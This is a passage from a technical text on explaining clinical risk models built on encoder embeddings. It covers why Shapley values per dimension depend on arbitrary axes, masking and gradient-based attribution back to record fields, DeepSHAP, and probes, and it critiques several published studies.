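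Turning the axes by 45 degrees changes the patient's values to (2.83, −1.41) and the weights to (1.41, 0). The score is still 4, since rotating both leaves a linear model's predictions alone, but the contributions are now 4 and 0. If the axes turn by an angle θ, dimension 1 contributes

$$(3\cos\theta+\sin\theta)(\cos\theta+\sin\theta)=2+\cos 2\theta+2\sin 2\theta$$

This takes every value from 2 − √5 to 2 + √5, and dimension 2 contributes whatever remains of the 4.

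| Angle | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 31.7° | 4.24 | −0.24 | 4 |
| 45° | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 76.7° | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 121.7° | −0.24 | 4.24 | 4 |

Every row gives correct Shapley values for its own axes and satisfies all four axioms. In an embedding with more dimensions, rotation can move one dimension's contribution anywhere between

$$\tfrac12\bigl(w\cdot z-|w||z|\bigr)\quad\text{and}\quad\tfrac12\bigl(w\cdot z+|w||z|\bigr)$$

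where |w| and |z| are the lengths of the two lists, and z again measures distance from the average. It is always possible to point one axis along the weights. That dimension then accounts for the whole score of every patient, and a SHAP chart would show one bar instead of 768, for a model that makes exactly the same predictions.

A frozen encoder's axes are fixed, so the contributions of its dimensions are repeatable. But if dimension 1 contributes 3, that number depends on both the patient and the axes that pretraining happened to produce, and a clinician cannot separate the two.

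Named features do not have this problem, because people change their units or coding one feature at a time. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, list as a desirable property that a temperature should get the same attribution in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. The patient's creatinine contributes 0.36 whether the laboratory reports 1.9 mg/dL or 168 µmol/L, as long as the developer converts the weight to match. Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2022), in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, prove more generally that any smooth, reversible re-encoding of each input on its own, such as taking the logarithm of creatinine, leaves the Shapley values unchanged, provided that the developer rewrites the same model instead of training a new one. A rotation mixes the dimensions, so the guarantee does not cover attributions to individual dimensions.

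### What it means to remove a dimension

The formula needs the model's output for every subset of inputs, but most models cannot run with inputs missing, so the software has to fill in the missing values. Chen and colleagues describe two common ways to do this. The marginal method takes the missing values from other patients, regardless of the known values. The conditional method uses only values that are plausible given the known ones. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two methods agree only when the inputs are independent. They conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and propose that every study report the ones it made.

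Marginal filling creates patients who could not exist. With named features, it might combine a pregnancy with an age of 74, which a reader would notice. Impossible embeddings are harder to spot. The embedding of three rare diseases in the previous section placed a patient with cystic fibrosis at (−0.5, 0.87) and one with sickle cell disease at (1, 0). Removing dimension 1 from the first patient's embedding by replacing its value with the second patient's gives (1, 0.87), which looks normal but matches no combination of the three diseases. This is harmless in a linear model, where only the averages matter. Boosted trees and neural networks also return a score for (1, 0.87), but their training data contained nothing like it, so there is little reason to trust the score or the contributions that depend on it.

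Conditional filling avoids impossible inputs, but it can give every input an equal contribution, whatever the model does with it. Sundararajan and Najmi describe an extreme case in which this happens because a patient shares no exact value with anyone else, so any one value identifies the patient. Embedding dimensions are long decimals that hardly ever repeat, so all 768 would get the same share. Software can avoid this by counting similar values as matches, but in the diabetes data that Sundararajan and Najmi used, the contributions changed with how similar the values had to be.

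The conditional method also assigns contributions to inputs that the model does not use. In the same diabetes data, a linear model used only three of ten inputs, but the other seven still received contributions because they were correlated with those three. Chen and colleagues consider both methods useful, marginal values for showing which inputs the model's formula uses and conditional values for showing which inputs carry information about its output. In a redundant embedding, where many small sets of dimensions carry the same information, the conditional method would spread contributions across many dimensions.

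### Why rankings change when a model is retrained

Readers usually treat an attribution chart as a ranking of which inputs matter most. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when inputs are correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking puts one input above another whenever the model's attributions do. A stable ranking is the same for every model the training procedure could produce. A complete ranking orders every pair of inputs, with no ties.

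The theorem's condition is that, for any two inputs in a correlated group, training can produce models that rank them in opposite orders. Caraker and colleagues call this the Rashomon property. Suppose one model relies more on creatinine and another relies more on BUN, the other marker of kidney function. A complete ranking must put one input above the other, and a stable ranking must keep that order for both models. Either order is unfaithful to one of the models, so the ranking can't be complete, stable and faithful at once. Caraker and colleagues verified the proof in the proof checker Lean. The condition can fail if the inputs are independent, if training always returns the same model, or if the algorithm has a built-in preference for certain inputs.

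The paper tested how often rankings change in practice by training boosted trees on synthetic data with 50 random seeds. When inputs in the same group had a correlation of 0.9, two models disagreed about the order of a pair 48 percent of the time, close to chance. They disagreed less than 2 percent of the time when the inputs came from different groups.

They then used a public breast cancer dataset with 30 named measurements. Two of these, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", have a correlation of 0.98 and also swapped places 48 percent of the time. Correlation alone was not enough to cause this. "Mean area" and "mean concave points" have a correlation of 0.82 but differ in importance, and their order changed only 2 percent of the time.

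Across the whole dataset, 37 percent of pairs swapped order in more than a tenth of comparisons. That figure is probably too high because each seed also used different test patients. With a fixed test set, it was 23 percent. For neural networks, it was 87 percent. Random error in estimating the Shapley values explains little of this instability, since repeated estimates for a single network produced unstable orders in only 11 percent of pairs.

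A hospital that only wants to describe the model it is running can give up stability and keep a faithful, complete ranking. The theorem matters when people read the ranking as a fact about the disease, or expect next year's model to produce the same ranking. Named features make changes in the ranking easier to interpret. If perimeter and area swap places, a doctor can tell that the explanation has hardly changed, because both measure size. Embedding dimensions have no such names, so nobody can tell whether the reason for the prediction is still the same if dimensions 412 and 87 swap places.

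Embeddings may also be more prone to this problem. Their dimensions are redundant, so many weightings should predict about equally well, and training could end on any of them. This is an inference, and how far it holds depends on the downstream model. A logistic regression with a ridge penalty has only one solution for a given dataset, so changing the random seed would not change its weights, although adding a year of new patients could.

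Caraker and colleagues suggest averaging the attributions of 25 or more models and accepting ties between interchangeable inputs. Averages of 25 models still disagreed about perimeter and area 30 percent of the time. Averages of 50 never disagreed, but the study had trained only 50 models, so those averages may all have used the same models. Averaging would make a ranking of embedding dimensions more repeatable, but it would not show what the top dimension represents.

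### Three published examples

*Harnessing Native-Resolution 2D Embeddings for Lung Cancer Classification* (Hoq, Tarbox and colleagues, 2025) predicted lung cancer from the CT scans of people at high risk because of heavy smoking. RAD-DINO, an encoder pretrained on chest X-rays, turned each slice of a scan into 768 numbers. A small neural network then gave each slice a cancer score, and the patient's risk was the average of these scores. On a test set in which about 6 percent of patients had cancer, the AUROC was 0.82, but it fell to 0.74 after the researchers adjusted the probabilities to match observed cancer rates.

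The SHAP chart from Hoq and colleagues shows the 20 dimensions with the largest average contributions. High values of two of them, F227 and F134, consistently raise the cancer score. A radiologist cannot look for F227 on a scan, and Hoq and colleagues acknowledge that the dimensions are not named imaging traits. The slice scores are much more useful, because a radiologist can open the highest-scoring slices and look for a nodule, but the model produces those scores without any attribution to dimensions. Hoq and colleagues also report that SHAP contributions were larger in a patient's two highest-scoring slices than in the next three. The efficiency axiom implies roughly this result, since the contributions for a slice add up to its score minus a reference score.

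The heart disease study by Yang, Men and colleagues (2025), *LLM-Augmented Symptom Analysis for Cardiovascular Disease Risk Prediction*, is much weaker. It used 20 invented descriptions of symptoms, such as chest pain and palpitations, which specialists labelled as high or low risk. Bio_ClinicalBERT, an encoder pretrained on clinical text, turned each description into 768 numbers, and a random forest (a collection of decision trees that vote) learned from 70 percent of the descriptions. A bar chart shows the ten dimensions with the largest decrease in impurity, which measures how well the trees' splits on a dimension separate high risk from low.

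With 14 training examples and 768 dimensions, some dimensions will look important by luck. Even if every dimension were independent random noise and seven of the examples were high risk, there would be about a one in three chance that at least one dimension separated the high-risk examples from the others perfectly. The paper labels its results "simulated", and its accuracy of 85.7 percent is impossible with the six descriptions left for testing, because five correct answers give 83.3 percent and six give 100. Yang and colleagues write that the dimensions provide a great deal of transparency, but they also write that the dimensions have no direct clinical interpretation, and a clinician could not learn anything about heart disease from the chart.

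Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging single-cell foundation models for accurate survival outcome prediction*, did more to find out what a high-ranking dimension represents. They used 8,776 tumour samples from 25 types of cancer. For each type, they entered the activity of the 1,024 genes most closely associated with survival into scFoundation, an encoder pretrained on single cells, which produced an embedding of 768 numbers. A neural network combined the embedding with the genes themselves and with clinical variables such as age and stage. Its average C-index, a counterpart of AUROC for survival times, was 0.724, compared with 0.681 for a network without the embedding.

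Embed-638 had the largest average contribution of any embedding dimension. In charts for two patients with lower-grade glioma, a brain tumour, it adds 0.01 to one patient's risk score and subtracts 0.01 from the other's. An oncologist could not act on either number. Liu and colleagues therefore looked at which genes were more or less active in tumours with high values of Embed-638. High values were associated with more immune activity and less activity in genes typical of nerve cells in glioma, but with less immune activity and more protein production in head and neck cancer. Patients with high values died sooner in both cancers.

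These patterns could be useful to a cancer researcher. But they also show that a high value of Embed-638 has opposite implications for immune activity in the two cancers, so a clinician could not interpret it the same way in both. This is not very surprising, because the encoder received a different list of genes for each cancer, with all other genes set to zero.

Liu and colleagues also argue that the embedding dimensions are more stable than genes, because the dimensions rank among the top fifth of inputs in more types of cancer. This comparison is biased towards the embedding, since all 25 models had the same 768 dimensions while the genes varied between models. In the two cancers the researchers examined closely, the rankings were consistent across training, validation and test patients. This is good evidence that a single model relies on the same dimensions for new patients, but it does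 not show that a retrained model would rely on them too.

### Treating the embedding as one input

A developer can avoid many of these problems by computing a single contribution for the whole embedding. *groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) applies the Shapley formula to groups of inputs, so that all members of a group enter or leave together. The software then never mixes two patients' embeddings, although it may still combine one patient's embedding with another's age.

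When the whole embedding is treated as one input, rotating it does not change its contribution. The proof by Amoukou and colleagues covers this case because it allows a single input to be a list of numbers, and a rotation is a reversible re-encoding of that list. In the two-dimensional example, the embedding contributes 4 at every angle. Treating it as one input also makes the calculation far smaller. With three named features and 768 separate dimensions, each exact Shapley value is a sum over $2^{770}$ subsets, so software has to take shortcuts or sample. With the embedding as one input, there are four inputs and each sum covers eight subsets.

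Suppose the hospital adds an embedding of the patient's note to its readmission model, and the embedding's dimensions together add 0.45 to her score. The score rises from −1.16 to −0.71, and her predicted risk rises from about 24 percent to 33. Her doctor learns that the note accounts for the increase and can read it, but the combined contribution does not show whether the missed doses, living alone or something irrelevant in the note raised her predicted risk.

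It may seem easier to compute a value for each dimension and add them up. For a linear score with marginal filling, this gives the right answer. Jullum and colleagues prove that it works more generally when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and the groups are independent. When inputs interact, the sum can be wrong. Take a model that multiplies one named feature by two embedding dimensions:

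$$f=x\,z_1z_2$$

Let all three inputs, the named feature and the two embedding dimensions, be 1 for the patient and 0 for the reference. The output is 1 if all three are 1, and 0 otherwise. By symmetry each input gets 1/3 of the credit, so the embedding's two dimensions get 2/3 in total. If the embedding is treated as one input, it and the named feature each get 1/2. If the model multiplied the named feature by all 768 dimensions, adding up the dimensions' attributions would give the embedding 768/769 of the credit, only because it has so many dimensions.

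A product of one named feature and one dimension would not cause this discrepancy, but interactions among three inputs can, and trees with three or more levels can learn them. With conditional filling, correlation between the groups is enough to cause it. In simulations with linear models, Jullum and colleagues found that the discrepancy grew as the correlation rose. Amoukou and colleagues found the same kind of error when software splits a categorical feature into several yes-or-no columns. In their example, the summed contributions often had the wrong sign.

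Adding up absolute values, as charts of overall importance often do, makes even the block's total depend on the axes. In the rotation example, the absolute contributions add up to 4 on the original axes and to 4.47 after a rotation of 31.7 degrees.

The block's contribution is easiest to interpret when the embedding contains information that the named features lack, such as the text of a note. If the developer embeds the whole record, creatinine enters the model twice, once as a column and once inside the embedding. The model can divide its weight between the two copies in many ways, so a small contribution from the creatinine column would not mean that kidney function hardly mattered. The cancer model of Liu and colleagues has this overlap, because its embedding is computed from genes that the model also uses directly.

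Attributions to single dimensions are still useful for some technical tasks that do not require knowing what a dimension means. If one dimension suddenly dominates every patient's score, the hospital may have changed the encoder or started cutting notes short. Marginal values suit this kind of debugging. Developers can also rank dimensions to decide which to keep, then check the smaller model's accuracy on new patients. An unstable ranking does little harm here, because it hardly matters which of two interchangeable dimensions the developer drops.

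## Tracing a prediction back to the original record

A doctor who cannot interpret dimension 412 can still read the record behind it. The encoder and the downstream model together turn that record into a risk, so a developer can treat them as a single function. If $x$ is the text of the record, $g$ the encoder and $f$ the downstream model, the score is

$$F(x)=f(g(x))$$

The explanation now refers to the fields or words of $x$, which have names. For a logistic regression, it also doesn't depend on the arbitrary choice of embedding axes, because rotating the axes doesn't change the model's scores.

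### Masking fields and encoding again

The simplest method works without access to the internals of either model. The developer deletes a field from the text, encodes the rest, runs the downstream model and notes how much the score changes. Suppose the hospital embeds the whole record of the 74-year-old patient from the readmission example, and the system gives her a score of −0.80, a risk of 31 percent. All the scores in this example are invented.

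| Record given to the encoder | Score | Risk (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | −0.80 | 31 |
| Without age | −0.85 | 30 |
| Without creatinine | −0.95 | 28 |
| Without the note | −1.25 | 22 |
| Without the admissions | −1.30 | 21 |
| Without the note and the admissions | −2.10 | 11 |

Her doctor learns that the system responded mainly to the admissions and the note, and can check both in the chart. But deleting one field at a time understates their combined effect, because each field partly makes up for the loss of the other. The score falls by 0.45 without the note, by 0.50 without the admissions, and by 1.30 without both.

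Shapley values take this into account by averaging over the orders in which the fields could return. If age and creatinine stay in place, the admissions add 0.85 when they return before the note and 0.50 when they return after it, an average of 0.675. The note adds 0.80 when it returns first and 0.45 when it returns second, an average of 0.625. The two averages add up to 1.30, but they no longer show the overlap. A system in which the admissions always added 0.675 and the note always added 0.625 would have the same Shapley values. If the admissions belonged to another patient, deleting them would lower the score by 0.675 in that system but by only 0.50 in this one.

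*TabSHAP* (Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi, 2026) applies field masking to a language model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned to predict heart disease or income from table rows written as text, such as "age:50". The language model makes the prediction itself, but the same masking works when a separate downstream model makes it. The method deletes whole fields because deleting single tokens can change "50" into "0", which gives the patient a false age instead of hiding the real one.

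The heart disease data have 13 fields, so there are 8,192 possible subsets of fields. Chaudhary and colleagues run at most 800 of them, always including the 13 that leave out a single field. A field's score is the average result of the subsets that contain it minus the average result of those that do not. This approximates a Shapley value without using the exact weights.

Each result measures how closely the model's output on a subset matches its output on the full record, not whether the risk went up or down, so a protective field can rank first. The method then subtracts the lowest field score from all the others and rescales them to add up to one, even for a patient whose prediction barely depends on any field. A hospital that wants to know what raised a patient's risk should record the change in the risk score instead, as in the invented table above.

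To test the ranking, Chaudhary and colleagues deleted the top-ranked fields one by one and tracked the probability of the original prediction. The probability fell faster than when they deleted fields at random, or in the order that SHAP gave for boosted trees trained on the same data. This is good evidence that the ranking describes the language model. However, the test deletes fields the same way the method does, so it would not reveal a distortion caused by deletion itself. On the income data, the rankings for the language model and the trees correlated at only about 0.65, and the language model gave more weight to wordy fields such as occupation. Explaining a simpler model trained on the same columns is therefore a poor substitute for explaining the system in use.

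### What a masked record represents

If the hospital's text format leaves out tests that nobody ordered, deleting the creatinine line makes the record look like that of a patient who never had the test. In the pneumonia data described earlier, the model gave patients without a kidney test a lower risk, presumably because they looked well. The fall of 0.15 after deleting the patient's creatinine could therefore reflect the apparent absence of a test rather than the value of 1.9.

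Nan, Wen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction* that replacing a value with "unknown" may by itself make a language model overestimate a person's risk of disease. They use the values of a reference person instead, so the contribution of being 79 is measured relative to that person's age, for example 40. This works well for age and creatinine, but a free-text note has no obvious average value.

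Masking single words produces even stranger records. In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 467 discharge summaries of patients with kidney stones to predict whether a hospital stay would be longer than the median. They explained it with LIME, which deletes random sets of words and fits a simple linear model to the resulting scores. They also wrote an artificial note about a woman with chest pain and made 500 broken versions of it. The model still gave a long stay a probability above 0.75 for 86 of these (17.2 percent), including one that began "Patient a 65-year-old with type diabetes".

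Broken text, like the impossible embeddings described earlier, is unlike anything in the training data. LIME gives less weight to the most heavily altered versions, but it still uses the model's responses to them to build its explanation. High scores for broken text do not by themselves make an explanation wrong, because the remaining words may still be good evidence of a long stay. The explanations also contained many function words and formatting marks. Miok and colleagues count "no" as uninformative, although it reverses the meaning of the symptom that follows it. Deleting whole phrases or fields would keep "no" with its symptom. In their deletion test on 20 summaries, deleting the first one or two words usually reduced confidence sharply, and deleting words after the fourth had little effect, so a long list of highlighted words would be mostly noise.

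Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show that masking can push predictions consistently in one direction. Their brain scan classifier changed its prediction from "tumor" to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant parts of the image, although the tumor was still visible. They correct for this by fitting a small linear adjustment to the model's outputs on masked inputs, which needs no access to the model's weights. In a system with a single risk score, the adjustment would only scale and shift the scores of masked records. It could remove a general bias towards low risk, but not an error in how the model handles one particular field.

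Masking also does not show what information the encoder drew from a field. The creatinine line contains a test name, a value of 1.9 and the flag "high", and deleting the line removes all three. A developer can test them separately by editing the line. If changing 1.9 to 2.9 does not change the score but deleting "high" lowers it, the system is probably responding to the flag and would not distinguish moderate from severe kidney failure. Each edit tests one guess, so this method cannot rule out that the encoder used information nobody thought to test.

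### Gradients through both models

When both models are differentiable, as with a neural encoder followed by a logistic regression, a developer can calculate the gradient, which measures how the score responds to small changes in the input. Words cannot change by small amounts, so the developer calculates the gradient with respect to the list of numbers that the encoder looks up for each token before it processes the text. The gradient alone can miss an important input. Suppose a score rises by one point for each unit of a signal until the signal reaches 1, then stays flat. For a patient with a signal of 2, the gradient is zero, even though the signal raised the score by 1.

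Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$IG_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the change of 2 gives the correct contribution of 1. A token's contribution is the sum of the contributions of all the numbers in its list. This sum is a dot product, so rotating the token lists would not change it.

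*Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (Du, Adamek and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a model that reads medical codes. Du and colleagues pretrained the model on about half of a 75-million-patient dataset, then fine-tuned it to predict outcomes including whether a patient would lose control of their asthma. The codes that contributed most to the asthma prediction were those for asthma severity and for drugs such as albuterol inhalers, as a doctor would expect. One drug can have several codes, so its contribution may be spread over several entries. Du and colleagues advise reading these entries together.

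Matching medical knowledge is only weak evidence that an explanation is faithful, because a method could highlight plausible codes that the model hardly used. The baseline is also artificial, since Du and colleagues set every number to zero, which does not correspond to any patient. The path from zero to the real record passes through inputs that match no medical code.

Each laboratory result in their model combines a code for the test with one of ten value ranges, and the method gives the pair a single contribution. To find out how much the values mattered, the researchers trained another version using the test codes without the values. The AUROC fell from 0.867 to 0.698 for predicting a low sodium result, but only from 0.682 to 0.676 for predicting loss of asthma control. A large contribution from a creatinine test in the asthma model might therefore reflect where the patient received care,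 because doctors order such tests mostly for hospital inpatients.

### Passing contributions back through a chain

Boosted trees have no useful gradient, because their output changes in jumps. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, describe a method called DeepSHAP that handles a neural network followed by trees. It first finds the contribution $\phi_k$ of each embedding dimension to the score, compared with a reference patient. It then divides the difference between the two patients on that dimension, $z_k-z'_k$, among the original inputs. If $\phi_{i\to k}$ is the part of this difference that comes from input $i$, the input's contribution to the score is

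$$\phi_i=\sum_k \phi_{i\to k}\,\frac{\phi_k}{z_k-z'_k}$$

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the patient is at (3, 1), the reference is at (0, 0) and both weights are 1, so the dimensions contribute 3 and 1 to the score. Suppose the note accounts for 2 of the 3 on the first dimension and the admissions for 1, while on the second dimension the note adds 2 and the admissions subtract 1. The note then contributes 2 + 2 = 4 to the score and the admissions 1 − 1 = 0. After a rotation of 45 degrees, the dimensions contribute 4 and 0 instead of 3 and 1, but the note still contributes 4 and the admissions 0. The dimensions are only a step in the calculation, and nobody has to interpret them. With trees, the contributions of the note and the admissions can still depend on the axes, because the trees' own predictions depend on them.

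Bertolini, Clevert and Montanari propose a similar idea for image encoders in *Explaining, Evaluating and Enhancing Neural Networks' Learned Representations* (2022). For each embedding dimension, they draw a map of the parts of the image that affect it, and they suggest combining the maps using weights from a downstream task.

Chen and colleagues tested DeepSHAP on a neural network that passes image features to boosted trees, which then recognise handwritten zeros. DeepSHAP was about ten times faster than methods that rerun the whole system on altered inputs. In a test that hid the top-ranked pixels, it performed about as well as the best of those methods.

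They also simulated a lender that receives a fraud score from one company and a credit score from another. An explanation of the lender's own model can only show that the scores mattered. With DeepSHAP, the lender sends each score's contribution back to the company that produced it, and the company divides the contribution among its own inputs without revealing its model. In the simulation, the fraud score depended heavily on the age of the applicant's oldest account, and the credit score on the time since the last missed payment. An encoder's vendor could do the same for a hospital if it agreed to and if it used the same reference patients as the hospital.

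How much each input contributes to a prediction depends on the choice of reference patients. In a model that predicts death within 15 years, a 74-year-old man's age and sex made large contributions when the reference group was the general population. When the reference group was other older men, his sex contributed nothing, his age contributed less and his physical activity contributed more. Neither result is wrong, but a doctor has to know which comparison the software made.

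DeepSHAP is an approximation, and it can give different contributions for two networks that compute exactly the same function. Chen and colleagues recommend it mainly for debugging and for finding leads to investigate. They suggest that exact methods or interpretable models may be more appropriate for high-stakes decisions.

### Word scores in a suicide risk model

Levy, Levis and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of Pretrained Large Language Models for Suicide Risk Prediction*, studied 27,241 US veterans, of whom 4,584 had died by suicide. They matched the veterans who had died to living ones with similar scores on REACH-VET, the risk model the Department of Veterans Affairs already uses. Matching makes prediction harder because it removes most of the differences the existing score can detect. They grouped patients into three REACH-VET risk tiers and used notes from the last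 30, 90 or 270 days, leaving out the final six days.

Three frozen encoders each turned every note into 768 numbers by mean pooling. Boosted trees then computed a risk for each note, and a patient's risk was the average over their notes. For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of trees on a bag of words (counts of single words and word pairs). They trained every model with and without 61 structured variables, such as age, diagnoses and prescriptions. The table shows the AUROC of the best encoder and of the bag of words.

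| Risk tier and days of notes | Embedding, text only | Bag of words, text only | Embedding, combined | Bag of words, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, 30 | 0.644 | 0.629 | 0.669 | 0.687 |
| Low, 90 | 0.641 | 0.611 | 0.690 | 0.687 |
| Low, 270 | 0.630 | 0.630 | 0.714 | 0.710 |
| Moderate, 30 | 0.593 | 0.546 | 0.698 | 0.689 |
| Moderate, 90 | 0.621 | 0.616 | 0.689 | 0.683 |
| Moderate, 270 | 0.624 | 0.596 | 0.683 | 0.675 |
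| High, 30 | 0.611 | 0.604 | 0.748 | 0.751 |
| High, 90 | 0.548 | 0.561 | 0.691 | 0.651 |
| High, 270 | 0.523 | 0.519 | 0.678 | 0.650 |

The best embedding beat the bag of words in seven of the nine text-only comparisons and in seven of the nine combined ones. Most of the gaps are small relative to the standard errors, which range from about 0.014 to 0.035. Choosing the best of three encoders also favors the embeddings. Clinical BigBird, the strongest encoder overall, beat the bag of words in only five of the nine text-only comparisons. The highest AUROC in the study, 0.751, came from a model that combined a bag of words with structured variables, so all of its inputs have names.

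To explain the embedding models, Levy and colleagues used SHAP to pick the dimensions that most affected the trees' predictions. They compared each word's values on those dimensions with the average for the whole note, and gave the highest scores to the words that differed most. They averaged these scores over a random sample of notes and published 40 words for each encoder.

| Encoder | Ten highest-ranked words | Rank of "suicide" |
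|---|---|---|
| Clinical Longformer | harm, minute, done, thought, suicide, see, continue, bed, veteran, attempt | 5 |
| BioClinicalBERT | blood, shift, minute, assessment, assistance, mental, assist, name, family, within | 33 |
| Clinical BigBird | call, name, note, veteran, time, pain, needed, patient, score, hour | Not in the top 40 |

Levy and colleagues describe the most influential terms as clinically salient, and some are, such as "harm" and "attempt", but many others are administrative. The score does not show whether "minute" came from notes about staff checking on a patient every 15 minutes, which would be relevant, or from the recorded length of an appointment.

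The word score is a heuristic, because the method never checks what a word does to the prediction. It does have some basis in how mean pooling works. If a note has $T$ tokens and an average of $e$, dropping token $t$ from the average while keeping the other tokens' numbers fixed changes it by

$$\frac{e-h_t}{T-1}$$

A word that differs more from the average therefore moves the embedding more, but it does not necessarily change the risk more. Suppose a note has three tokens whose values on an important dimension are 0.3, −0.6 and 0.9, with an average of 0.2, and the trees assign a higher risk above 0.18. The second token differs most from the average, but removing it raises the average to 0.6, which is still above the threshold, so the risk stays the same. The first token differs least, but removing it lowers the average to 0.15, so the risk falls. The word score would rank the second token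 above the first, which is the wrong order for their effect on the risk.

The score also has no sign, so a word that lowers the risk can rank as high as one that raises it. And in a real note, deleting a word changes the embeddings of the words around it. The researchers chose this method because gradients do not work with boosted trees. They could have deleted words or sentences and rerun the whole system, or used a chain method such as DeepSHAP.

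### Translating embedding rules into clinical rules

Lotfian Delouee, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules*, tried to turn a rule about embedding dimensions into one that a doctor can read. For each of six datasets, they trained an encoder to predict the outcome, rather than using a general pretrained encoder. A decision tree then learned rules from the embeddings. One rule for diabetes required dimension 5 to be above 0.44 and dimension 11 to be at most −0.21. They used gradients and attention weights (which measure how strongly the encoder draws on each feature) to find the five clinical features that most affected those dimensions. They then trained a new tree with at most two levels to predict from these features which patients the embedding rule would select. The resulting rule was glucose above 127.5 mg/dL and body mass index above 29.8.

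| Dataset | Rule from original features | Embedding rule | Translated rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pima diabetes | 0.623 | 0.610 | 0.779 |
| Cleveland heart disease | 0.675 | 0.985 | 0.717 |
| Adrenoleukodystrophy | 0.986 | 0.863 | 0.862 |
| Adult income | 0.618 | 0.589 | 0.734 |
| CDC diabetes | 0.532 | 0.549 | 0.758 |
| Readmission with diabetes | 0.537 | 0.526 | 0.753 |

The study calls these figures AUROC and computes them as the average of sensitivity (the share of patients with the outcome whom the rule selects) and specificity (the share of the others whom it leaves out). For a rule with only a yes-or-no output, this average equals the area under the curve. But a narrow rule scores low even if every patient it selects has the outcome. A rule that selected a tenth of the patients with diabetes and nobody else would score only 0.55. The figures are therefore not comparable with the AUROC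 of a model that estimates each patient's risk.

They also do not measure whether the translation is accurate. A perfect translation would select the same patients as the embedding rule and get the same score. In the heart disease data the score fell from 0.985 to 0.717, so the two rules must disagree about at least 27 percent of patients, averaging the rates among those with and without the outcome. In the CDC data the score rose from 0.549 to 0.758, which implies that the rules disagree about at least 21 percent, averaged the same way. Lotfian Delouee and colleagues treat that rise as a success, and it may be one for prediction, but it also means that the new rule does not describe the old one. The translated rules generally selected more patients, 15 to 40 percent compared with 5 to 15 percent, which would explain part of the improvement.

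The paper describes the translated rules as independently trained trees, not approximations of a black box. But they were trained to imitate the embedding rules and then scored only against patients' outcomes. If the translated rules are meant as explanations, the study should report how often they agree with the embedding rules. A hospital could judge them by their own accuracy if they are meant as replacements, but they would not explain the original model's predictions. A fair test of replacements would also include a two-level tree trained directly on the outcome, because the translated rules' advantage over the original-feature rules might come from the shape of their trees.

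The heart disease result needs particular caution because the dataset has only 303 patients, about 60 of them in the test set. One of its translated rules predicts disease when a patient reaches a heart rate above 149 and has an ST depression (a change in the heart's electrical trace) of at most 1.4. A cardiologist would expect the opposite, since a high heart rate during exercise and little ST depression are both reassuring. The labels may have been reversed. The embedding rule mentions only dimensions 12 and 1, so nobody could have noticed the problem from it.

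### Access and computing cost

Field masking works even when a vendor hosts the encoder and returns only embeddings, but the hospital must send the vendor many altered copies of each record. Gradients and DeepSHAP require the encoder's weights, or a vendor willing to do part of the calculation.

Exact Shapley values require 16 encodings per patient with four fields, and almost 17 million if 24 laboratory measurements are separate fields. Sampling 800 subsets is feasible, but if each encoding took half a second, one explanation would still take nearly seven minutes. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025), which examines language models that classify financial tables, gives the computation required as a main reason why few researchers have applied SHAP to such models. Du and colleagues preferred integrated gradients to masking because the number of runs does not grow with the length of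 the record. Grouping the measurements into a few fields, such as all kidney tests, also saves time and avoids splitting the credit between creatinine and BUN.

Another way to reduce the computation is to encode each field separately. *Schema-Adaptive Tabular Representation Learning with LLMs for Generalizable Multimodal Clinical Reasoning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this in a dementia model. It uses a hosted OpenAI encoder to turn each field's description into an embedding, and multiplies the embedding by the field's value when that value is a number. A later network combines the fields. Because each embedding belongs to one named field, the paper's SHAP chart lists entries such as a history of seizures or of Parkinson's disease, and a developer can remove a field without encoding the others again. However, the encoder never processes one field in the context of another.

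All of these methods require the exact text that the encoder received and the same version of the encoder. A hospital that stores only the embeddings can still recompute a patient's risk years later, but if the vendor has retired the encoder, the hospital can no longer find out which parts of her record affected the prediction.

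## Finding clinical concepts inside an embedding

A hospital that has lost access to its encoder still has the stored embeddings, and for past patients it also has the charts. It can therefore look for a known fact, such as missed doses, in the numbers themselves. A search of this kind can support three different claims:

- The embedding contains the concept: somebody could work out from the 768 numbers whether the patient misses doses.
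- The concept lies along a direction: a weighted sum of the dimensions is enough to work it out.
- The downstream model used the concept when it computed the patient's risk.

Only the last claim is about the prediction, and it can be false when the other two are true.

### Probes and directions

A probe is a simple model that predicts a known property from an embedding. A linear probe is a logistic regression with the embedding $z$ as its input. Suppose a nurse reads 2,000 notes and marks the ones that mention missed doses. A developer trains the probe on 1,500 of the notes and gets an AUROC of 0.9 on the other 500. The embedding therefore contains information about missed doses that a weighted sum of its entries can extract. If a linear probe fails but a small neural network succeeds, the information is there but does not lie along one direction. If both fail, either the concept is missing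 from the embedding or 1,500 labels are too few to find it.

The developer needs the 500 unseen notes because, with 768 dimensions, a linear probe can perfectly separate almost any 100 patients, even with randomly assigned labels. The developer also needs to compare the probe with a model that uses only related variables, because the probe can succeed by detecting those instead. If age and past admissions alone predict missed doses with an AUROC of 0.85, a probe score of 0.9 is weak evidence that the embedding contains information about the missed doses themselves.

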